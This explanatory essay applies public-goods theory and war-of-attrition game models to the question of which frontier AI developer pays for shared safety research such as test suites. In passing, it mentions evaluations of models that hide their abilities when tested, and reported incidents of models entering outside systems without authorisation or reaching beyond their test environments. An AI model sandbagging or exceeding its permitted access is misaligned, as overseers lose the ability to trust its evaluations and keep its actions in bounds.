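# Who pays for shared AI safety research: the war of attrition over public goods among frontier developers

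## What shared safety research is and why a developer may leave it to others

Shared safety research is work on the safety of advanced AI whose results help developers other than the one that pays. It includes alignment research, tools for testing AI systems, and independent testing. Because the results spread, a developer can benefit from a rival's spending without matching it, so it may prefer to wait to see whether the rival spends first.

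Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It addresses a danger that the economist Li Gan (2026) describes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, which is that more capable models are more likely to pursue unintended goals and are harder to control. Safety evaluations test what a model can do, such as how much it would help somebody plan a biological attack, or how it behaves, such as whether it hides its abilities when it can tell it is being tested. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include both kinds of test in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which they drew up with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. An independent evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that runs such tests or checks the developer's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a demanding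 version, in which outsiders get deep and secure access to information the company does not publish.

Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. In late 2026 the American ones include Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. These five and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The voluntary accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and board oversight. Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

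Safety research is expensive, and much of the expense is computing power. A developer uses the same chips to serve customers, build stronger models and make models safer, so chips used for safety work neither earn money nor advance the next model. In the reference scenario in Gan's paper, 50 percent of computing power goes to stronger models, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety. These shares are assumptions, not measurements of any company. A developer that raises its safety share gives up sales or progress on stronger models, and it bears that loss alone.

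The benefit is harder for a developer to keep to itself. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), treats safety research as a stock of knowledge that also makes later, stronger models less dangerous. With the numbers Gan assumes, a year of work at the 5 percent share cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. If a developer publishes what it learned, its rivals' models can become safer too, even though the rivals gave up no sales or speed.

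### Public goods and free riding

Economists call something a public good if one party can use it without leaving less for others, and if others cannot easily be kept from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) sorts goods by these two properties. An oil reserve is a private good because burning the oil uses it up and the owner can fence it off. Fish in the open ocean can also run out, but nobody can fence them off. A satellite network is a club good because many people can use it at once and the operator decides who gets access. A stable climate is a public good because it meets both conditions.

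Free riding means using a good while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose a suite of tests for dangerous biological knowledge costs $3 million to build and is worth $4 million to each of five developers. A developer that was sure nobody else would build the suite would build it and come out $1 million ahead. But it would come out $4 million ahead if a rival built it, so each developer has a reason to wait for another to build it.

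The problem is different if the suite is worth only $2 million to each developer. Nobody will then build it alone, however long they wait, although the five together would gain $10 million from a $3 million expense. The developers need a way to share the cost. It seems important to distinguish these two situations because they look the same from outside, with five companies saying they would like a suite and none building it.

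One developer's risks also affect the others. In Gan's model of competing labs, a catastrophe at any one lab destroys what every lab stands to gain, but a lab that speeds up counts only its own share of the added danger, which is a third if there are three equal labs. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) similarly models two firms that both permanently lose their profits if there is a disaster. These models explain why a developer may care too little about danger. They explain less about who pays for research, because Gan's labs all put a fixed share into safety, and safety in the two-firm model advances at a constant rate that neither firm can change.

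*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) examines robustness, the capacity of companies and institutions to cope once prevention has failed. Robustness benefits many parties, but the costs fall on those who slow down or keep emergency capacity on standby. Mengesha therefore expects free riding, as well as holdouts, companies that refuse to accept a burden unless the same rule binds their competitors.

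### Which safety work meets the definition

"Safety work" covers a lot of different activities, and only some of them are public goods.

Published methods and open tools best fit the definition of a public good. A hundred developers can run the same open-source test suite, and it works no worse for the hundredth. Blomquist and colleagues make this point about evaluation tools, testing frameworks and safety protocols, but add that, unlike clean air, these need people to build and maintain them. Someone therefore has to keep paying after the first release. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that exploratory research in particular may be undersupplied, because research costs a lot up front and much of its value spills over to others.

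Bengio and colleagues are more hopeful. They call safety research an area of mutual interest, at least outside sensitive intellectual property, and argue that the parties can share much of what researchers learn with little or no harm to their competitive position. This may well be right, but it concerns results that already exist, and a company may be willing to share a finished tool yet still prefer that someone else had paid to make it.

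Safety work on a developer's own product mostly doesn't count as shared safety research. A filter tuned to one company's chatbot protects that company's users and reputation, and a rival with a different model cannot simply copy it. Everyone benefits a little if the chatbot causes no disaster, but the company gets most of the benefit, so it has a business reason to pay for the filter.

Access to unreleased models is something like a club good, because the developer decides who gets it. In May 2026 the US government signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give US Govt Early Access* reported that developers often give the government's test centre versions with reduced safety guardrails so that its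 staff can look for national security risks. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public over safety concerns. Outsiders can study such a model only with the company's permission. The findings of an outside test can still become a public good, but only if somebody publishes them, and even a well-funded evaluator has little to publish without access.

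Safety research also requires computing power, funding and specialised staff. Blomquist and colleagues note that all of these can run out and that an owner can withhold them. The knowledge may be free to everyone once it exists, but the people who produce it are scarce and developers compete for them. A researcher who spends the year on one company's product does not spend it on a shared test suite.

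### What the 2025 paper accepts and doubts

Blomquist and colleagues wrote the fullest treatment of AI safety as a public good. The sixteen co-authors come from the University of Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Beijing-based Concordia AI and elsewhere, and they note that not all of them agree with every point. They accept the basic economic argument that companies bear the full cost of safety measures but cannot capture the full benefit, so markets may provide too little, and companies, governments and research institutions may all rely on others to invest. They also use the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", meaning actors with enough resources and enough to gain that they provide a public good whatever others do. Blomquist and colleagues apply this idea to powerful states, but it applies just as well to a very large developer.

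They have several doubts about the framing, two of which matter a great deal for who pays. One is that the framing could discourage the spending it is supposed to encourage. If everyone expects companies to share their safety advances while still bearing the cost, a company has less reason to invest.

Blomquist and colleagues call the other the "safety-capability paradox". Safety research often makes models more capable, or needs capable models to begin with. They think that monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms can mostly be separated from capability, while technical alignment research, reliability work and methods for supervising AI at scale mostly cannot. Research that also improves the product brings a private return, meaning a benefit only the payer gets, so a company may fund it without waiting for anyone else. But the company then has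 a commercial reason to keep the results to itself. If that is right, developers may be least willing to share the alignment research they most want to fund, and one would expect free riding on the separable tools.

Their remaining worries are more political. Calling safety everybody's responsibility could take pressure off the few companies and states that create most of the risk. Poorer countries may think safety requirements will slow their development, and governments dislike handing authority to international bodies. Companies can also present capability research as safety research.

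The paper argues mainly by analogy with climate change, nuclear safety and public health, and it ends with a list of research questions. It has no figures on what any developer spent, held back or delayed, so it makes free riding on safety research plausible but doesn't show whether developers do it.

### How contributions combine

Free riding also depends on how separate efforts combine. The amount of a public good may be the sum of what everyone contributes, as economists had usually assumed, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that sometimes only the smallest contribution counts, and sometimes only the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the three cases with a city's defences. The city may have one wall whose strength depends on the total work of its builders, one wall of uneven height that is only as good as its lowest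 point, or several walls of which only the highest matters.

The danger from a careless developer resembles that of the uneven wall, because if one company lets a dangerous model loose, the others' care does not undo the damage. A mild example came in the autumn of 2026, after Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into outside systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the White House accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures. Six companies signed it, and three had disclosed the incidents that Mascellino lists. The comparison with the wall is inexact because the dangers from all labs add up in Gan's model, so a careful lab still reduces the total.

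Free riding is less of a problem when overall safety depends on the lowest effort, because a developer cannot leave its own carelessness for a rival to fix. Varian finds that each party matches the least careful one, since any effort beyond that is wasted, so the result depends on whoever has the least to gain relative to its costs. More research does not necessarily help. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which suggests that the problem in those cases was a failure to adopt them.

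The amount of research a grant pool funds depends only on the total contributed. In Varian's simple model, the party with the highest benefit relative to its cost pays for everything and the others pay nothing. That party may not be the one that could do the work most cheaply. If all the parties are alike, adding more of them does not raise the total, even though each new beneficiary raises the amount worth spending. Taken literally, the model implies that no pool would have more than one paying member. Where several members do pay, they probably gain something besides the research or have an agreement that keeps them contributing.

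A test suite is closer to the city with several walls, because one good suite can serve every developer and a second, slightly worse one adds little. Hirshleifer found that public goods are most undersupplied in this case. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory in experiments where the players moved in turn. The theory predicted the least free riding when the smallest contribution counts and the most when the largest does, and the results strongly confirmed it. However, the players were not companies with boards and reputations. A real test suite also mixes the two cases, since one developer can build it for all, but each has to run it on its own models.

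The war of attrition, in which each party puts up with delay in the hope that another will pay, fits this last case most directly, because a single payment ends the wait for everyone. It fits a grant pool less well, since a developer can put in a little now and more later. It hardly fits carelessness at all, because no rival can be careful on a developer's behalf. Varian's analysis of players who move in turn explains the waiting. If two parties value the good about equally, the first to move contributes nothing, and the second then finds it worthwhile to pay for the good itself. Frontier developers have no fixed order of moves, so each can act as though it has already declined to pay, and nobody has the test suite as long as they all do this.

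## The war of attrition between identical developers

Game theorists took their model of this kind of waiting from biology. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) analysed displays, contests in which two animals threaten each other without fighting until one retreats. The animal that stays longer wins the territory or the mate, but both lose the same amount of time and energy while the contest lasts.

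No fixed level of persistence is stable if every animal adopts it. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and every animal gives up after spending 4. Each wins half its contests, so it gains 5 and spends 4 on average, for a net gain of 1. A mutant that holds out slightly longer wins every time and nets 6, so its offspring take over. But persistence can't keep rising, because once every animal is ready to spend 6, each loses 1 per contest on average, and a mutant that retreats at once does better.

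Maynard Smith found that a random pattern is stable, in which an animal that is still displaying is equally likely to give up in the next moment however long the contest has lasted. If the prize is worth V, each animal is then prepared to spend V on average. The contest ends when the first one gives up, and by then each has spent V/2 on average. Each has an even chance of winning V, so the expected gain is zero, the same as from retreating at once.

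This pattern implies that contests should vary a lot in length and that nobody watching should be able to tell who will give up. An earlier study of Siamese fighting fish, which Maynard Smith cites, agreed rather well with both predictions. Announcing a long stay does not make rivals retreat, because if it did, every animal would announce that it will stay forever. A company's announcement that it will never pay for a shared test suite is presumably ineffective for the same reason.

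Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, applied the war of attrition to a public good that one person can supply for everybody, as when one villager fights the dragon and makes the whole village safe. Here "giving up" means paying. The party that pays, called the provider, still gets to use the good, so the prize for holding out is only the cost saved. Li (2023) points out in *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* that a party that values the public good highly therefore gives in sooner, whereas an animal that values a territory highly holds out longer.

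In Bliss and Nalebuff's model, everybody values the good equally, but each person has a different cost of providing it, known only to them. Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994) summarise the result in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*: people with higher costs choose to wait longer, so the person with the lowest cost provides the good first. Although the good still comes late, Morath (2011), in *Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance*, calls this outcome efficient in the sense that the person with the lowest cost provides it.

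### How long two developers wait

The mathematics is easiest if the developers are identical and know it. Suppose a suite of evaluation tools is worth v = $300 million to each of two developers and costs whichever one builds it c = $100 million. Both discount the future at r = 10 percent a year, so a benefit that arrives a year late is worth about 10 percent less. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

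A developer that pays for the suite today has a net gain of $200 million. Waiting a month delays that gain, which costs about $1.67 million, but saves the developer the whole $100 million if the rival builds the suite during that month. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the rival has more than a 1.67 percent chance of paying that month.

The general version uses the provision rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a party pays, given that nobody has paid yet. Over a short time dt, waiting costs r(v − c)dt. If the others together have a provision rate of h, waiting saves c with probability h × dt. The cost and the benefit are equal when

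h = r(v − c)/c

This is the indifference rate, the others' provision rate at which a developer has no preference between paying now and waiting a little longer. In the example it is 0.10 × 200/100 = 0.2 a year.

Suppose both developers behave the same way. If each expected the other to pay at a rate above 0.2 a year, both would wait, so neither would pay at that rate. If each expected a rate below 0.2, both would pay immediately, and the expectation would again be wrong. The only rate consistent with these expectations is 0.2 for each developer. Their combined rate is 0.4 a year, so the suite arrives after 2.5 years on average.

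Each developer provides the research at the rate that keeps its rival indifferent between providing it and waiting. A developer's own payoffs affect its rate only because they are the same as its rival's. Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, derives the two-player equilibrium in the same way, by finding what each player must do to make the other willing to wait.

Neither developer provides instantly, meaning that neither has a positive probability of paying at the very start. If both might pay then, each would prefer to wait a moment and see whether the other had paid. Li shows that identical players never provide instantly, and that all of them have some chance of paying soon after the start.

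The time until somebody pays also varies widely around the average. With a constant rate of 0.4 a year, the chance that somebody pays within the first year is about one in three, and the chance that nobody has paid after five years is about 14 percent. A single quick or slow payment is therefore weak evidence about whether a war of attrition took place.

The model's randomness is more naturally read as the result of private information than as a company's board rolling dice to decide when to fund a test suite. In Bliss and Nalebuff's version, each person has a definite waiting time that depends on a cost the others cannot see, so the others can only assign probabilities to how long that person will wait. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) describe the same change in the literature on animals, where hidden differences such as hunger replaced deliberate randomising.

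### What the delay costs

Paying now gives a developer $200 million, so if it is indifferent between paying now and waiting, the whole war is worth $200 million to it. A direct calculation gives the same result. When the suite arrives, one developer gets $300 million and the other $200 million, for an average of $250 million. Discounting for the delay multiplies that average by 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, which leaves $200 million. Morath finds the same payoff, v − c, in a two-player version where waiting has a direct cost and any deadline is far enough away.

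The two developers therefore end up with $400 million between them. If one had paid at once, they would have had $500 million, which is $600 million of benefits minus $100 million of costs, so delay loses them $100 million. As in the animals' contest, where the expected gain is zero, waiting leaves a player no better off than giving in at the start.

With five developers, each is indifferent between providing the good and waiting when the other four together provide it at a rate of 0.2 a year, so each provides at a rate of only 0.05. The combined rate is 0.25 a year, and the mean delay is four years. For N developers, the combined rate is N/(N − 1) times the indifference rate. The last column below gives the share of the good's value lost to delay.

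| Developers | Provision rate of each (per year) | Combined rate (per year) | Mean delay | Available if one pays at once | Lost | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.5 years | $500m | $100m | 20% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 4 years | $1,400m | $400m | 29% |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.222 | 4.5 years | $2,900m | $900m | 31% |
| Very many | close to 0 | close to 0.20 | close to 5 years | grows with the group | grows with the group | close to 33% |

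The group loses $100 million to delay for every developer except one, which is as much as it saves by paying for the suite only once. The group therefore ends up no better off than if every developer had built its own copy on the first day.

Each developer is less willing to pay when there are more of them, but the total delay has a limit. Even in a huge group, somebody pays after about five years on average, because if the others were any slower, every developer would prefer to pay at once. Bliss and Nalebuff found a similar limit when costs are private. In Li's restatement, the share of the good's value lost to delay in a very large group approaches the lowest possible cost divided by that value. If the good is worth $300 million, a third of its value is lost when the lowest possible cost is $100 million, and a tenth when it is $30 million. Delay disappears only if the lowest possible cost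 is zero, since a large enough group will then include somebody who can provide the good for almost nothing.

The wait is very sensitive to the ratio of the good's value to its cost. The $3 million suite of biological tests described earlier, worth $4 million to each of five developers, would take 24 years on average at the same discount rate. Multiplying both the value and the cost by ten would not change the wait. Doubling the discount rate halves the wait but doubles the loss from each year of waiting, so the total loss from delay stays the same.

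Levin also allows for direct losses during the wait. If each developer lost $10 million a year to accidents until the suite existed, the indifference rate would rise from 0.2 to 0.3, and two developers would wait 20 months on average instead of 30.

Private returns also shorten the wait. Bilodeau and Slivinski give the example of chairing a university department, which may bring prestige, a pay rise and less teaching, and they note that good enough perks solve the problem of finding a volunteer. A private return of $50 million would cut the net cost of the suite to $50 million, and two developers would then wait one year on average. With a private return above $100 million, a developer would pay at once regardless of what it expected its rival to do, and the game would no longer be a war of attrition.

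### When developers do not know each other's values

The constant provision rate depends on each developer knowing what the suite is worth to the others. Li studies players who know the cost but not each other's values. Some may be stubborn types, who value the good at less than its cost and never pay.

Suppose that the suite still costs $100 million, but that its value to each of two developers is equally likely to be any amount between zero and $300 million. Each developer has a one in three chance of being stubborn. Under Li's formula, the combined provision rate starts at 0.4 a year, as before, but falls to about 0.14 after five years without payment. The developers that value the suite most pay early, so a long delay suggests that those still waiting do not value it much. If values are private, then, a good that nobody has paid for in five years is less likely to be paid for in the sixth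 year than it was in the first. This prediction is easier to test than one about the average delay.

Adding developers has two opposing effects. It becomes less likely that all of them are stubborn, with the chance falling from 11 percent for two developers to below half a percent for five. But each developer that does want the suite waits longer. Li proves that these effects cancel exactly when every value in the range is equally likely. The loss from delay is then a third for any number of developers, counting cases where nobody ever pays as a complete loss. The effects need not cancel with other distributions of values, so it seems unsafe to assume that a larger industry always makes the problem worse.

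### One pays now and the others never do

The equilibrium described so far is symmetric, meaning that every developer uses the same strategy. The game also has other equilibria. An equilibrium only requires that no developer can do better by changing its strategy alone.

If one developer is certain that its rival will never pay, it should pay at once, because $200 million today is better than $200 million later or nothing. The rival, expecting this, has no reason to pay. Bilodeau and Slivinski show that for every member of a group there is an equilibrium in which only that member pays, immediately. Five identical developers therefore have at least five equilibria with no delay, as well as the symmetric one.

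Immediate payment by one developer wastes nothing, as Levin notes. The provider gets $200 million, the same as it would expect from the symmetric equilibrium, and the other developer gets $300 million, which is $100 million more. But each would rather the other paid. Differences in their costs or values can help settle who does, but identical developers have to rely on something else.

For animals, that something else can be arbitrary. Maynard Smith showed that a rule such as "whoever arrived first stays" can be stable even if arriving first gives no advantage in a longer contest. The paper describes an experiment in which a male hamadryas baboon that had watched another male pair with a female left the pair alone. When the experimenters reversed the two males' roles with a different female, the other male held back. The opposite rule, under which the first arrival always retreats, would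 also be stable.

Private information does not remove this problem in general. Nalebuff and Riley found a continuum of unequal equilibria when contestants have hidden values, even if the only visible difference between them has no effect on their payoffs. Developers could in principle settle on an equally arbitrary rule, for example that the company that built the last suite also builds the next one. The war of attrition is therefore hard to test as a model, because both immediate payment and a long wait are consistent with it. But its symmetric equilibrium can be tested, because it gives definite predictions about rates and delays.

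Each developer would expect $250 million from tossing a coin to decide who pays, compared with $200 million from waiting. Maynard Smith remarks that rational contestants would toss a coin, with the loser retreating at once. But the developers would have to agree to the toss, and the loser would have to keep its word. Li assumes that cooperation and coordination are prohibitively costly. If that is wrong for an industry, the war of attrition probably doesn't describe it, and the companies may simply split the cost.

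Morath studies a version with two players and a deadline, when a random draw decides which of them pays. If the deadline is close enough, both players wait for the draw and do better than in a war without a deadline. In the example, this happens if the deadline is less than about 2.2 years away. A draw after one year would be worth about $226 million to each developer, since each has an even chance of paying and the suite arrives a year late. With a distant deadline, the developers go back to randomising, and each can again expect only $200 million.

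### How people behave in the laboratory

Economists have tested symmetric wars of attrition on people playing for small amounts of money. In *Less fighting than expected*, Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008) ran 22 sessions with 282 participants at the University of Mannheim. They knew of no earlier experiment on the war of attrition itself. Most participants played a war of attrition, and 44 played a related auction for comparison.

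The players competed in pairs for a prize of 100 units, worth half a euro. A clock ran on the screen, and each second cost each player an amount that only that player knew. In the main version, this amount was between 2.20 and 4.40 units, with every value in the range equally likely. The first player to press a button lost, the other won the prize, and both paid for the seconds that had passed. Most participants played 24 rounds and changed partners every six.

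Only one player won the prize, so the game was closer to the animal contest than to a public good. The strategic problem is much the same with two players, because when one gives up, the other gets what it was waiting for. In equilibrium, a player with a cost of 3.30 units a second should give up after about 18 seconds, having spent about 61 units. Players with lower costs should hold out longer, and a player with the highest possible cost should give up at once.

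The participants followed this general pattern, and those with higher costs gave up earlier. But Hörisch and Kirchkamp estimate that the 82 people who played the main version with the running clock waited about 18 percent less than predicted, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 30 percent. The pairs also spent about 21 percent less than the equilibrium prediction.

Hörisch and Kirchkamp considered whether the players were quietly cooperating, since they met the same partner six times in a row, but behaviour was about the same in sessions with a new partner every round. The players also did not move closer to the prediction with experience. Risk aversion is a more plausible explanation, because in theory it makes people give up earlier, but it cannot fully account for the result. In another version, players entered their maximum waiting time beforehand instead of watching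 the clock. This should make no difference with two players, yet their waiting times were only about 8 percent below the prediction, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. The paper does not explain the difference.

If developers also gave in 18 percent sooner than predicted, the two in the example would wait about two years on average instead of two and a half. It is hard to know whether results from games that last seconds carry over to companies deciding about $100 million, but a game closer to a public good gives some support for the direction of the error. Otsubo and Rapoport (2008), in *Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemmas over a Finite Horizon*, studied groups in which one volunteer is enough, volunteering is costly, and everybody's payoff falls while they wait. The players were identical and knew all the payoffs. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander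 Effect*, reports that they too volunteered earlier than the theory predicts.

Campos-Mercade tested the effect of group size. One participant, the "victim", lost money over time until somebody in a group of one, two or four bystanders paid a fixed cost to stop the loss. Most bystanders who were alone helped immediately. Most waited several seconds in groups of two, and they waited longer in groups of four. This matches the prediction that each party becomes less willing to pay as the group grows.

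However, victims with four possible helpers got help sooner than those with fewer, and were more likely to get it at all, whereas the theory predicted that help would come later in larger groups. Campos-Mercade attributes this to the roughly 30 percent of participants who never helped in any group, and who resemble stubborn types. At that rate, a victim with one bystander has a 30 percent chance of getting no help, while the chance that four randomly chosen bystanders would all refuse is less than 1 percent.

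This is a serious problem for the version in which two developers wait 2.5 years and five wait four years. That prediction depends on everyone knowing that each developer wants the suite enough to pay for it. If some might not, adding developers raises the chance that at least one will pay, and the laboratory results suggest that this effect can outweigh the added incentive to wait. However, the bystanders in the experiment were paying to help somebody else and may have had moral reasons that companies lack. They also varied in how much they cared, whereas a company's interest in a test suite might be easier for its rivals to guess.

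*The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma* reports another experiment, in which the same players faced the problem repeatedly. Players with equal costs mostly took turns volunteering. Turn-taking avoids delay and spreads the cost. It needs no outside authority, but players must expect the game to continue. Frontier developers may be in a similar position, since new models keep creating a need for new tests. If they took turns, different companies would probably pay for successive tools, each fairly promptly.

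## The war of attrition between unequal developers

Similar developers can easily take turns, but one developer may want a test suite far more than another. The method for identical developers still gives an answer when developers value the suite differently, but the answer is strange.

Suppose again that either of two developers can provide a suite for $100 million and that both discount the future at 10 percent a year. Developer A values the suite at $900 million and developer B at $150 million. A year's delay costs A a tenth of its $800 million net gain, or $80 million, so A keeps waiting only if B's provision rate is at least 0.8 a year. B's net gain is only $50 million, so B keeps waiting if A's provision rate is at least 0.05 a year. In the mixed equilibrium, where both developers randomise, B therefore provides at a rate of 0.8 a year and A at 0.05. The suite arrives after 14 months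 on average, and B pays for it 94 percent of the time.

So the developer that wants the suite less nearly always buys it. If A came to value the suite at $1.7 billion, A's provision rate would stay the same and B's would double, so B would pay 97 percent of the time. If A found a way to build the suite for half the cost, B's rate would rise even more. In a contest over a prize, the matching result is that the player who wants the prize more gives up faster, which Myatt (2005) calls "quirky" in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*.

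B expects the same $50 million whether it pays today, in five years or never, so it has no reason of its own to pay as quickly as a rate of 0.8 implies. If A believed that B's rate was only 0.7, A would expect waiting to save it $70 million a year and cost it $80 million, so it would pay at once. B, expecting this, would never pay. If A believed that the rate was 0.9, A would wait, and B would do best to pay at once. A small mistake in either direction therefore leads to an equilibrium in which one company pays immediately. Identical developers have this problem too, but their similarity is at least a reason to expect them to behave alike.

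Most predictions of interest depend on which equilibrium the developers reach. If either developer pays at once, the two together gain $950 million. In the mixed equilibrium their expected gain is $850 million, and B usually pays. A expects $800 million in the mixed equilibrium and would get the same by paying on the first day, which would leave B $100 million better off. This makes immediate payment by A attractive but doesn't show that A will pay. Economists have offered three arguments that unequal players should not end up in the mixed equilibrium.

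### Reasoning backward from a last date

Bilodeau and Slivinski select one equilibrium by assuming that the game ends. Suppose the suite is worth $90 million a year to A and $15 million a year to B for the next 20 years, after which it is obsolete. (At a 10 percent discount rate, these yearly amounts would be worth $900 million and $150 million if they lasted forever.) For simplicity, we ignore discounting here.

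B will not spend $100 million on less than 6.7 years of benefits, so it never pays after year 13.3. Paying remains worthwhile for A until year 18.9. If nobody has paid by year 13.3, A knows that B never will. A then pays immediately, because the remaining years of benefits are worth $600 million to it.

B can foresee this. At year 10, B would gain $50 million by paying, but $100 million by waiting until year 13.3 for A to pay. Waiting is better for B at any point after year 6.7, so B does not pay between year 6.7 and year 13.3. A would lose $90 million a year for nothing by waiting through that period, so it pays at year 6.7. B can foresee that too, and by the same comparison does not pay during the first 6.7 years. A therefore has no reason to wait at the start of the game, so it pays on the first day and B never pays.

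With discounting, a developer's last date is

T − (1/r) × ln(b/(b − 1))

where T is the end of the horizon and b is the ratio of benefit to cost if the benefits lasted forever. This ratio is 9 for A and 1.5 for B, so at a 10 percent discount rate their last dates are about year 18.8 and year 9. The developer with the later date pays. Other things equal, that is the one with the higher ratio of benefit to cost, the more impatient one, or the one that will benefit for longer. Bilodeau and Slivinski note that professors close to retirement should therefore be less likely to volunteer as department chair. The result holds for any finite horizon, however long, and they take this as a reason to expect the same outcome when there is no horizon at all.

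They also allow for people who care how the job gets done. A developer might prefer tests of its own design to a rival's, for example. This doesn't change who pays as long as each developer would still rather leave the job to any of the others than do it itself. If a developer would rather pay than let a rival design the tests, the game is no longer a war of attrition, and companies may compete to pay.

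The argument requires that every developer know all the developers' payoffs and the end date, and that part of the cost be a single payment. If the whole cost were a running expense, such as the salaries of the people who maintain the suite, a developer might find it worth paying until the end date, and there would be no earlier cutoff to reason from.

The result also doesn't depend on how much the developers differ, which seems suspicious. If the suite were worth $15.1 million a year to A instead of $90 million, A's last date would be only 16 days later than B's, yet A would still be certain to pay on the first day. It is hard to believe that a company would spend $100 million now because of a 16-day gap thirteen years away.

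### A small chance that a developer never pays

Another way to select an equilibrium is to suppose that a player might never give in. *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* (Nalebuff and Riley, 1985) suggested this for animals, some of which become enraged and fight to the death. If there is even a small probability that an animal will do this, only one equilibrium remains.

Myatt models two unequal players competing for a prize. Each knows how much it values the prize, but knows only the probabilities of the other's possible valuations. Each player also has a small probability of being unable to quit. As this probability shrinks to zero, the player considered less likely to value the prize very highly almost always quits at once, even if it in fact values the prize more. A distant time limit has the same effect, and so does a rule that makes the winner pay for part of the time it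 was prepared to fight.

The result looks different for a public good, where the prize for holding out is the cost saved. Both A and B would save $100 million, but waiting costs A $80 million a year and B only $5 million. Waiting would use up A's saving in 15 months and B's in 20 years. A is therefore the weaker contestant because it wants the suite more, so it ends up paying for the suite.

The effect appears when each developer has a 1 percent chance of being stubborn and the values for developers that are not stubborn stay at $900 million for A and $150 million for B. While the war lasts, B must still pay at a rate of 0.8 a year and A at 0.05. At B's rate, the chance that it has not yet paid falls to 1 percent after 5.8 years, so a B that is still waiting must be stubborn. An A that is not stubborn pays as soon as it is sure that B is, so it can't still be waiting after 5.8 years. But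 A's rate would take 92 years to bring it to the same point, so A must be more likely to pay than that rate implies. The extra probability can't fall at a predictable moment later in the war, because B would wait for it. It must fall at the very start, when A pays with a probability of 98.7 percent.

The probability that A pays at the start depends on how much the developers differ. If A valued the suite at $170 million instead of $900 million, the probability would be only 73 percent. With a 10 percent chance of stubbornness, it would fall to 48 percent. This is more believable than a result in which A always pays at the start, however small the difference.

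Myatt also finds that the added chance must be extremely small before exit becomes instant. In one example, the average valuations are 1 and 2/3, and fighting until the time limit would cost ten times the stronger player's average valuation. A weaker player with a median valuation has the higher valuation 37 percent of the time and wins 15 percent of the time. If the time limit were pushed back indefinitely, it would almost never win.

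If this is right, a war of attrition between clearly unequal players should rarely last long, and long delays need another explanation. Myatt suggests that a player might fight on because it hopes new information will make it look stronger. Similarly, a developer that everyone expects to pay for a shared suite might hold off in case a rival soon appears keener.

### When payoffs fluctuate

Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2019), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, study a war in which payoffs vary randomly over time and the two players get different payoffs from giving in. They show that if strategies depend only on current conditions, neither player randomises in equilibrium, however small the fluctuations or the difference between the players. The mixed equilibrium survives if payoffs are steady or if both players get the same payoff from giving in.

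The reason is roughly that each player has its own critical level of conditions, at which it would concede to a rival that would never give in. In the usual mixed equilibrium, both players begin to randomise at the same level, which works only if their critical levels coincide.

The argument counts against the equilibrium in which B pays 94 percent of the time, but it does not establish that A pays instead. Murto (2004) modeled firms leaving a market and found that the firm with more staying power may leave first. Georgiadis and colleagues extended that model.

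Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2022), in *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, dispute even the narrower conclusion. They allow a player to give in with some probability each time conditions reach a particular level, and they find a mixed equilibrium between unequal firms, with real delay. In their example, two firms would get different amounts from selling their assets and leaving a market. The firm that would get less randomises at its critical level, and the other leaves for certain if conditions fall to a lower level. While both remain, their market values move in opposite directions. In *Mixed Markov-Perfect Equilibria in the Continuous-Time War of Attrition*, Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2024) give an example in which every equilibrium is mixed. Fluctuating payoffs therefore seem to be the weakest of the three reasons for expecting no delay.

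### Unequal developers with private values

Companies rarely know exactly what a test suite is worth to a rival. Li, in a version of the paper dated October 2026, analyses any number of players who differ in their costs, discount rates and possible values. All players know one another's costs and discount rates, but each player's value is private. Each player also has some chance of being stubborn, and that chance need not be small. As with identical developers, the combined provision rate falls the longer they wait.

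Suppose that A's value is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $900 million, and B's any amount from zero to $150 million. In Li's equilibrium, A pays at the start if its value is above $150 million, which happens 83 percent of the time. With a value that high, A has no reason to wait, because even a B with the highest possible value would take too long to pay. If A does not pay at the start, B learns that A's value is below $150 million. The two are then in the same position as identical developers who may not want the suite much, and on average they lose two-thirds of its value because it arrives late or never. Counting the games that end at the start, the average loss is 11 percent.

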